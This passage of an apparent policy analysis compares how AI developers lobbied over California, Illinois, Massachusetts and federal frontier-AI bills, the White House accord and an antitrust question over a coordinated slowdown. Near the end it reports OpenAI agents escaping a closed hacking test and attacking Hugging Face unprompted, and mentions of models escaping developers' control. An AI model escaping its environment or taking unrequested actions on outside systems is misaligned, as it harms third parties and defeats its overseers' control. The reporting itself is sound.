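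These were opinions, though, and lawmakers had no way to check them. Alder, the developer in the earlier example that wanted frequent tests, could produce a contract to prove what a test cost. Anthropic didn't say how many people worked on its protocol, how long the tests took or what they found. An official reading the letters couldn't tell whether a "feasible" burden meant a hundredth of the cost of training a model or a tenth. Anthropic had also already built its protocol, so the bill would have been easier for it to obey than for a developer starting from nothing.

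Its most specific evidence, about the ambiguities and the reporting deadline, supported a weaker bill. No developer had a reason to contradict it on those points, since they would all rather have 15 days to report than three. To learn whether three days was workable, lawmakers would have had to ask someone outside the industry, perhaps a regulator that already receives incident reports from hospitals or airlines.

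### California tries again

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. OpenAI opposed it and wanted California to accept a developer's federal or European commitments instead. After the legislature voted, Meta called the bill a step in the right direction.

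SB 53 looks a lot like what Anthropic proposed in its first letter about SB 1047. Developers write their own frameworks, the state enforces honesty about them, and no new division prescribes their contents. The usual deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, as Anthropic requested in 2024.

Anthropic's influence could explain why SB 53 resembles the bill it wanted a year earlier, but at least two other explanations fit. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Anthropic credited this group when it endorsed SB 53. Wiener also needed a bill that Newsom would sign, so he was likely to write a milder one after Newsom vetoed the strict one. The 15-day deadline is the best sign of direct influence because the number is so specific, though somebody else could have chosen it.

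SB 53 also lacks a rule Anthropic had called essential, which would have made developers share liability for a catastrophe that a poor safety plan helped to cause. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that if a law required only openness, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 does allow fines of up to $1 million, but these are small for companies of this size. Anthropic supported it anyway and praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill.

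### A different line-up in Europe

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore on the same side in Europe in the same summer that they disagreed over SB 53. This suggests that OpenAI didn't object in principle to safety commitments of this kind, and that its objection to SB 53 had more to do with having to satisfy California as well. But a company may sign a code it dislikes. The Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs, and signing gives companies a simpler way to prove they comply. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had reportedly lobbied against the relevant part of the Act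 before it passed, so their signatures may show only that they had lost that argument.

### A quarrel and an agreement in Illinois

In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for the most serious harms their models might cause, as long as they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

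Anthropic's opposition to the bill shows that a developer will sometimes argue against a benefit it would share, even protection from lawsuits, which had looked like the clearest example of something all developers want. The opposition was also consistent with Anthropic's 2024 position that fear of liability would make developers write good safety plans. However, Anthropic may not have sacrificed much. A developer gives up little by opposing a bill that seems unlikely to pass, and Anthropic might accept a shield with stricter conditions.

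Both companies supported another Illinois bill, SB 315, and took part in its negotiations. The law made Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. Journalist Rebecca Kern, as reported by Broadband Breakfast, says the two companies helped shape both this law and New York's RAISE Act before they passed. That is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between a letter and a law, but it doesn't show which company was responsible for which clause, or which of their requests lawmakers refused.

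The audits mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires. An annual audit against rules the developer largely writes itself may be a sensible start, but because the two companies agreed on it, neither had much reason to tell Illinois lawmakers what it would miss.

### Four months or a year in Massachusetts

The question of how often outsiders should examine a model came up directly in Massachusetts that July. The state Senate was considering an economic development bill that would have required developers to adopt safety frameworks. At first it only set up a commission to consider matters such as whether they should have to hire outside auditors, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. Then the Senate adopted an amendment, the text of which is in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026),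 that made two kinds of outside check compulsory:

- once a year, an auditor would check whether the developer had complied with its duties under the law, including its safety framework;
- at least once every 120 days, an evaluator would assess how dangerous the models themselves were, including how far they could automate AI research.

The evaluators would see unredacted documents and the developer's most capable models, including any it had not released. They would have to say whether they disagreed with the developer's published risk assessment, and then publish a report. The developer would normally pay them, but could not make the payment depend on what they found. To protect trade secrets or security, it could stop them from taking notes or copying documents.

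Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI preferred that other states follow Illinois. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* places Google on OpenAI's side. Anthropic and OpenAI had already taken opposite sides on SB 53 and SB 3444, and their letters about SB 1047 had reached very different conclusions, although some accounts treat the Massachusetts dispute as the first open split over a binding rule.

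OpenAI argued that frequent reviews would delay the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the dangers lawmakers feared. The amendment doesn't require a developer to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. A delay is still possible, since evaluators would take up the time of engineers preparing a release, and a developer might prefer to wait for a good report. OpenAI has presumably worked with outside testers often enough to estimate the delay, but in Ryan's account it gave no estimate.

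Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's work on state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be more like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He meant this as a criticism, but lawmakers can also take from it that the two checks examine different things, and that the Illinois audit could miss dangers the Massachusetts evaluations might find. The dispute was about how deep the checks should go as well as how often they should happen, so a compromise on twice-yearly Illinois-style audits would have given Anthropic's side much less than it seemed to.

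Anthropic's praise for the bill was no more precise. Neither company is reported to have said what an evaluation costs, how many days it takes or how often earlier ones had found something the developer's own staff had missed. The choice between four months and a year should depend on those facts. Anthropic may also have expected the evaluations to burden its competitors more than itself.

The amendment moved the bill towards what Anthropic wanted, but that doesn't mean Anthropic was responsible. Senator Rush proposed it, and the Senate's documents don't record who suggested it to him. Lawmakers can want independent evaluations for their own reasons, and the committee's bill had already mentioned auditors.

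By late November 2026 the House and Senate had approved different versions of the economic development bill. NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) listed it among the bills still with a committee of negotiators from both chambers, who have until 5 January 2027 to agree or the bill dies. Thirteen bills were stuck at that stage, according to Boston 25 News' *Mass. senator says Beacon Hill ‘paralysis’ is delaying energy affordability bill* (2026). The House and Governor Maura Healey would both have to accept the AI evaluations, which Healey had not included in her original proposal.

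The bill may pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) shows that the bill also covers housing, electric scooters and the return of happy hour. If it fails because negotiators can't agree on housing, OpenAI and Google will get what they wanted without having persuaded anyone.

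| Measure | Developers' positions | Point in dispute | Evidence offered | Change in the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Anthropic: support if amended, later cautiously favourable. OpenAI: oppose. Google: oppose unless amended. Meta: concerns. Musk (xAI): support | Enforcement before harm; state or federal control; open models | Anthropic: experience of two launches. OpenAI: no costs | New agency abolished and early enforcement narrowed; Wiener acknowledged Anthropic's influence | Vetoed |
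| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic: support. OpenAI: oppose. Meta: favourable after passage | Whether federal or European commitments should be enough | Mainly arguments about duplication | Disclosure replaced SB 1047's stricter duties; several possible causes | Law |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed one chapter. Meta refused | Whether the code exceeds the AI Act | Meta: legal objections | None clearly due to the split | In use |
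| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | OpenAI: support. Anthropic: oppose | Protection from liability | No known figures | None known | Not known to have passed |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic: support | Little in public | Given in negotiations | Both helped to shape it; their contributions are unclear | Law; audits from 2028 |
| Massachusetts evaluations, 2026 | Anthropic: support. OpenAI and Google: oppose | Evaluations every four months or yearly audits | OpenAI: risk of delay, without an estimate | A commission to consider audits became compulsory audits and evaluations; cause unclear | Undecided in late November 2026 |

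### What five companies propose

Developers' positions on individual bills show how they respond to text someone else wrote. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares what five companies ask for in their own proposals. It uses each company's main policy statements, all recent except Microsoft's, which dates from 2023, and does not include xAI.

| Company | Blocking a release | Outside audits | State law |
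|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block dangerous ones | Yes, with detailed rules on independence, such as assigning assessors at random | States keep their laws unless a federal law is at least as strict as Anthropic's proposal |
| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre; silent on whether it could stop a release | Yes, in every state law | State laws as a bridge to a national standard; security reviews left to the federal government |
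| Google | Developers certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Yes, yearly, at first checking whether a company followed its own process | No explicit position on overriding state law |
| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator would license models | Outside testing as part of licensing | Its president, Brad Smith, has criticised the current patchwork |
| Meta | Rejects review before release; would share partly trained models and staff with government | Not mentioned | Discusses only cooperation with the federal government |

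The companies differ most on blocking a release. Under Anthropic's proposal, an official could stop a developer from selling a model. Google would instead have the developer declare that its model met the requirements, to a body that depends on the industry for funding. Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. The companies disagree about who should make the final decision, and better information about testing would not resolve that.

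Anthropic has changed its own position substantially. In 2024 it wanted to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division and said the state should not enforce the contents of a safety plan. By 2026 it was asking for an agency that could stop a launch. At least part of this change is what Anthropic had told Newsom to expect, though a critic might call it opportunism. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic said that a more prescriptive system could make sense in as little as two or three years, once people knew more about which precautions worked. It also said then that the risks were growing quickly.

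The developers disagree less about audits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accept them, although Google would start by checking whether a company follows its own process, and Anthropic worries more about who picks the assessor. A lawmaker who wanted a yearly audit could probably get all three to agree to one, though Meta might still object.

### How much of the disagreement is about whether to regulate

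Most developers now say they want some regulation, but they differ over how often it should apply, what it should cover and which government should be in charge. Meta is the main exception, because it rejects any review before release and proposes few rules that would bind it.

Arguments about which government should regulate can hide a disagreement about whether to regulate at all. In a 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, OpenAI said that Congress should act instead of the state. It endorsed three federal bills: one to give legal backing to the government's AI Safety Institute, one to widen access to research resources and one to support AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a frontier developer to do anything. Anthropic wrote on the same day that it also saw a case for federal rules but feared Congress would not pass them in time. In November 2026 Congress was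 still debating what such rules should contain. In practice, a preference for federal regulation over SB 1047 was a preference for leaving California without a binding rule on frontier safety until SB 53.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, but it has since supported SB 315 and said that every state law should require independent audits. It may have changed its mind about the risks, or it may have decided that state laws were coming anyway and that it would do better to help write them. Either way, its dispute with Anthropic in Massachusetts is much narrower than their dispute in 2024, and evidence is more relevant to it. Developers' test records could help lawmakers a great deal in deciding whether a year is too long to wait between evaluations, though not in deciding whether California or the federal government should regulate AI.

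## What the developers still seek together

While Anthropic argued with OpenAI and Google over Massachusetts, all three were asking for federal rules. In September 2026, their leaders and the heads of Meta and xAI signed the same safety document at the White House. On the pessimistic view, what the companies agree on matters more than their open disputes, because nobody with inside knowledge has a reason to challenge it.

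### Clubs and trade associations

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is mainly a technical body whose members compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities and have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A regulator would benefit from much of this work. But one with few testers of its own will probably start from the industry's methods, so the Forum may influence what counts as a good test without lobbying for it.

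The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, lobbies for one federal AI standard in place of many state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also opposes individual state bills. It testified against a broad AI bill in Connecticut in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it.

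A company can leave much of this work to its association. Google's main policy statement, as Pielemeier and colleagues read it, takes no explicit position on whether federal law should override state law. But when the White House asked for comments on its AI plans in March 2025, Google explicitly supported overriding state laws that affect frontier models. A member can also take a softer public position than its association. CCIA and Chamber of Progress, both backed by Google, opposed SB 1047, while Google left room for amendments and Meta only registered concerns.

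That doesn't prove that either company was hiding its real view. An association has many members, some of which care more about a bill than others, and outsiders rarely know who pushed for its position. Associations also differ. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council as supporters of a federal draft that would have imposed safety duties on large developers while overriding some state laws. A sponsor of the resulting bill later quoted nine organisations praising it, and CCIA was not among them.

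Industry associations do not always win. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Much of the technology industry had wanted the ban, though Anthropic had opposed it.

### Three proposals for a regulator

In June and July 2026 the heads of three rival developers each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares them by the existing bodies they resemble:

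- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether an aircraft may fly. A federal agency could block a model's release from the day it opened.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers, which the industry pays for and the government oversees. Reviews before release would be voluntary at first and might become compulsory.
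- Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum, led by the United States, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

All three wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before the public could use them. They also wanted the United States, rather than individual states or rival countries, to set the rules, and they wanted those rules to cover only the few models capable of catastrophic harm.

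The three companies agree more than one would expect from their quarrels, and some of what they agree on serves their interests. Axios notes that they already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

The agreement also doesn't cover the most important decision, which is whether a developer can release a model that an outside tester has found dangerous. Amodei's agency could forbid the release. Hassabis's body might at first have no power to do so, and Altman's forum would rely on the threat of lost access. A politician who heard that all three companies favoured independent testing could easily think they agreed on this too.

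The largest companies also get to discuss the rules in private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August White House meeting on regulating frontier models, attended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Smaller developers complained that they couldn't see the resulting rulebook, so they had no way to check whether their concerns were justified.

### The call to slow down

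On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Under his plan, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators unilaterally. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to persuade authoritarian ones to join.

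Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Alberto also names Hassabis as a supporter in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Meta, which opposes delaying releases, disagreed.

The supporters did not all mean the same thing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about one of Amodei's two worries, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

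Many people suspected a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a race for customers and investors makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Companies that were behind should therefore have refused, but Musk, at least, was behind and still agreed. He may have done so because he gave up nothing by agreeing, or because he thought Amodei was right.

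### The case for agreeing to wait

The argument for coordination holds even if no developer is unusually virtuous. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, could each delay their next model by three months to fix safety problems. Each delay makes a serious accident less likely and saves each company $300 million in expected losses, because an accident at one would also drive away the other's customers. If both wait, each loses $100 million in sales. If only one waits, it loses $500 million in sales, $400 million of which goes to its rival.

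The table shows how each company does, in millions of dollars, compared with what happens if neither waits.

| | Birch waits | Birch releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Alder waits | Alder +500, Birch +500 | Alder −200, Birch +700 |
| Alder releases now | Alder +700, Birch −200 | Both 0 |

Alder and Birch each do better by releasing now, whatever the other does. So both release, although each would be $500 million better off if both waited. The public would also be safer, but the table doesn't include that benefit.

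If the companies face this choice with every new model, patience might be enough to keep them cooperating. The condition that applied to the lobbying campaign, δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P), gives a threshold of 200/700, or about 0.29. But if releasing first could win a company $10 billion, the threshold would rise to 0.95, and most companies would break the agreement. Each would also have to know whether the other was really waiting. An article in Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. According to the article, a coordinated pause may be among the most valuable forms of safety cooperation, and uncertainty about competition law discourages companies from working together on safety at all.

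The same table could describe a cartel. The numbers would be identical if the companies gained $300 million from each delay because customers kept paying high prices for old models. Whether the public gains depends on where the money comes from, and the companies know much more about that than anyone else does.

### Why waiting together may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts judge agreements under the Act in two ways. Some, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", whatever their benefits. Courts judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm.

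An agreement to slow down could be an output restriction because better models are what the developers sell. Amodei suggested limits on the computing power used in training, on how developers carry out training runs, and on the use of AI to improve AI. Any of these could give customers less improvement each year. A court might be more lenient toward companies that jointly funded safety research but set their own timetables, though that would leave the race between Alder and Birch unchanged.

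A safety motive may not excuse an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that stopped its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because antitrust law assumes that competition serves the public. Congress can make an exception for a field where it thinks competition is dangerous, but an industry can't make one for itself.

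American law gives companies much more freedom to lobby the government together than to make agreements with each other. In a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned together against lorry firms, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint efforts to influence legislation, even if the aim is to hurt a competitor. Four developers can therefore lobby together for yearly tests instead of quarterly ones without much legal risk, but they may break the law if they privately agree to test for longer before each release. Competition law restricts some cooperation that could help the public, while allowing much of what people usually mean by capture.

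### The request for an exemption

It isn't clear how much protection the companies wanted. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei asked for less in his essay. He thought government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. A waiver for conversations would let companies compare dangerous test results, while one that covered the slowdown itself would also let them agree on release dates.

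Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was hostile: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. Ferguson's worry about the combination is reasonable. An exemption alone would let the developers agree to slow down, but a newcomer could overtake them. Regulation alone might keep newcomers out, but the developers would still have to compete with each other. With both, they might avoid competition from newcomers and from each other.

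The Justice Department was more welcoming. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance. Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. That statement is a good precedent for warnings about a dangerous flaw in a model but a poor one for release dates, because it was about technical threats, not output or business plans.

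Two former officials also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, a former chair of the commission, said that existing laws already dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that genuine safety work was legal anyway. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked specialists in November, and its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but many wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

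Guidance has a serious weakness, though, because it only tells companies what the government will do, and private citizens can sue as well. Four consumers did so on 18 September, in *Buist v. Anthropic*. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want three times their losses in damages and a court order against the agreement.

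The consumers' complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". By their account, Amodei made the offer and the other executives accepted it. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation, and Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers have no leaked emails and don't claim that the safety worries are fake.

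Agreeing with an essay is weak evidence of a contract, particularly when Musk seems to have meant something different by it. The weeks of joint work are more awkward for the companies, but they could have been about safety research, which is usually legal. Although the complaint contains only allegations, a company's lawyers might well read it and advise silence, including about information a competitor needs to fix a dangerous model.

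A simpler way around the problem is for Congress or a regulator to set the pace, so that the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. But they would then have a strong reason to lobby over how fast the rule let them go, and a regulator would depend on them to learn what pace was safe.

### What everyone would sign

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, attended but did not sign.

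The one-page accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it, and a committee of independent directors oversees everyone involved. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. It provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to work out standards, as Mascellino (2026) also notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

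| Company | What it had asked for in public | What the accord contains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency that can block a model; a coordinated slowdown | Neither |
| OpenAI | Outside audits in every state law; a stronger federal testing centre | Outside assessment, but only as a promise |
| Google | An industry-funded standards body under government supervision | Meetings about standards, without the supervision |
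| Meta | No official review before release | No official review before release |

The accord is closest to what Meta wanted, as you would expect of a document that needed everyone's signature. Mark Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step". Meta also made a concession on outside audits, which its own policy proposals had not mentioned.

The companies are not the only ones to blame for the missing parts. Trump had rejected the call to slow down and probably would not have signed anything that required it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing yourself, which suited the president as much as any developer. A company that wanted stricter rules might also have thought a weak promise better than none. Congress could later mistake the accord for the industry's considered view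 of what safety requires, when it contains only the terms nobody objected to.

### Anthropic's draft bill

An association or an accord can hide what a particular company wants, though a leaked document sometimes reveals it. On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had privately given members of Congress a draft bill that would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine each developer regularly, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on what they found.

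CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes when the government could stop a model under the proposed bill. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal body could suspend the model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused anything near that much harm.

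The draft would also override state rules on public disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that Democrats have largely resisted weakening state safeguards in this way. In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", so the draft contradicts that position unless it would itself be a strong federal law.

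Several critics thought it was not. Ketan Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused the company of putting its business and political interests ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought the bill reasonable and more than other developers had offered, but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. Anthropic's draft gave officials almost no power to write detailed rules and made an emergency shutdown harder, but it was better on auditors, who would work continuously and have a clearer right to information.

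Bullock also suggested an innocent reason for the limits. A president who disliked a company could abuse the power to shut it down. Anthropic had grounds to worry about this, because the Pentagon had banned it in February and Washington had made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But the same limits would also protect a developer from a conscientious regulator, and they would protect Meta and Google as much as Anthropic. In Olson's terms, Anthropic would have paid for something the whole group could enjoy, though there is no evidence that the others asked it to.

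Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz reproduces most of the reply and disputes it point by point.

| Criticism | Anthropic's reply | Mowshowitz's objection |
|---|---|---|
| It overrides too much state law | It leaves states free to act on child protection, whistleblowers and liability; a new version will make their role clearer | The federal standard is not strong enough to justify the exchange |
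| A model is too hard to block | Courts should act quickly, but need a meaningful standard to prevent abuse | Officials should stop the model first and argue in court afterwards |
| The threshold for harm is too high | It comes from California law; Anthropic is open to changing it | The attack on Hugging Face would not have met it |
| It ignores the summer's incidents | A court could halt a model's use inside the company; developers must report escapes that reach outside systems | The power over internal use is a big improvement |

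The row on blocking is the most revealing. In June Amodei wanted an agency that could stop a release, while the October draft made the agency ask a judge. Anthropic could say it had stayed consistent, since both are powers to block a model, but a developer could resist the second much more easily. A court hearing may be a sensible protection if an official has to prove danger within a week, but the delay might matter a great deal if a model could do irreversible harm in a day. The government would probably have to rely on an evaluator the developer had chosen and paid, and Cimino said Anthropic was still working on how to stop developers shopping around for a lenient one.

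The leak did some good. Outsiders read the text within a day or so, found the weak points and got a public promise to change one of them, without needing a complaint from any of Anthropic's competitors.

### A federal floor

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the FRONTIER Act in June as part of a 269-page draft, then introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July. It requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes another member of Congress, Sam Liccardo, as saying that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

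As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in much the same three areas as Anthropic's draft. Such a clause would probably block the evaluations every 120 days that the Massachusetts Senate approved. OpenAI and Google would then have won their Massachusetts argument with Anthropic in Congress, and Anthropic's own draft might have had the same effect.

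On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed this to "floor" preemption, under which stricter state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that somebody would still have to decide which laws count as more protective. A yearly check might be stricter than one every four months if it is far more thorough.

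A floor is worth much less to the developers than a single federal standard, which would save them from having to satisfy dozens of legislatures. A floor would add federal requirements to whatever the states impose. The developers might still prefer it to no federal law, since states with no law of their own may be content with the federal one. CCIA would have to decide whether to accept audits and incident reports in return for a benefit that any large state could take away by passing a stricter law.

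Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan's co-author, Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December and that she might go ahead without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new ones. Any bill that has not passed by January will have to start again, but Democrats will then control both chambers, so Trahan has little reason to accept a weaker version now.

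Anthropic moved in the same direction. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control. Anthropic's October draft had no such limits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Amodei's essay alongside OpenAI's interest in pacing. Amodei also wrote that the White House accord had advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. That is generous to the accord, which calls for an outside auditor but doesn't guarantee the auditor the same access as an employee.

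### How much the developers really share

| Position | Who holds it | How far the agreement goes |
|---|---|---|
| Rules should cover only the most capable models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Real |
| An outsider should check each developer | All five large American developers, through the accord | Real in principle; they differ over who chooses the outsider and whether the law should require it |
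| Federal rules should replace many state laws | OpenAI and Google; Meta through CCIA; Anthropic if the federal law is strong | Wider than the companies' main policy statements suggest |
| The industry should slow down | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not Meta | Mostly in name; Musk expected research to continue at full speed |
| Government should be able to stop a model | Anthropic, through a court in its draft; perhaps Google later | Limited; Meta opposes review before release |
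| Competition law should make room for safety agreements | Anthropic wants a narrow waiver; OpenAI won't wait for one | Unclear, because reports differ on what the companies requested |

Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the companies' agreement on a policy is not enough to make it capture. All the developers accept outside checks, but so do many people who distrust them. A coordinated slowdown could cost the companies a lot of money and still be what the public needs.

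Replacing state law is a better candidate for capture. It would benefit every large developer, CCIA campaigns for it on its members' behalf, and even the developer most favourable to regulation put it into a private draft. If Congress replaced state audits with weaker federal ones because the industry asked, that would meet most of the definition of capture. So far it has not done so. The Senate rejected a ban on state laws almost unanimously, and the main House bill is moving towards a federal minimum that states could exceed.

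## Whether rivals reveal what a regulator needs to know

The developers mostly gave lawmakers opinions about bills. A regulator deciding whether to stop a model, or how often to test it, also needs to know what has gone wrong inside the companies. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into other organisations' computers and did other things nobody had asked for. If rivalry brings out facts about hazards, competitors should have revealed at least some of these incidents.

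### Who made the incidents public

The most serious one began at OpenAI. In July, during a test of hacking ability, its agents escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, but OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how OpenAI found out. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that an internal investigation had turned up. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

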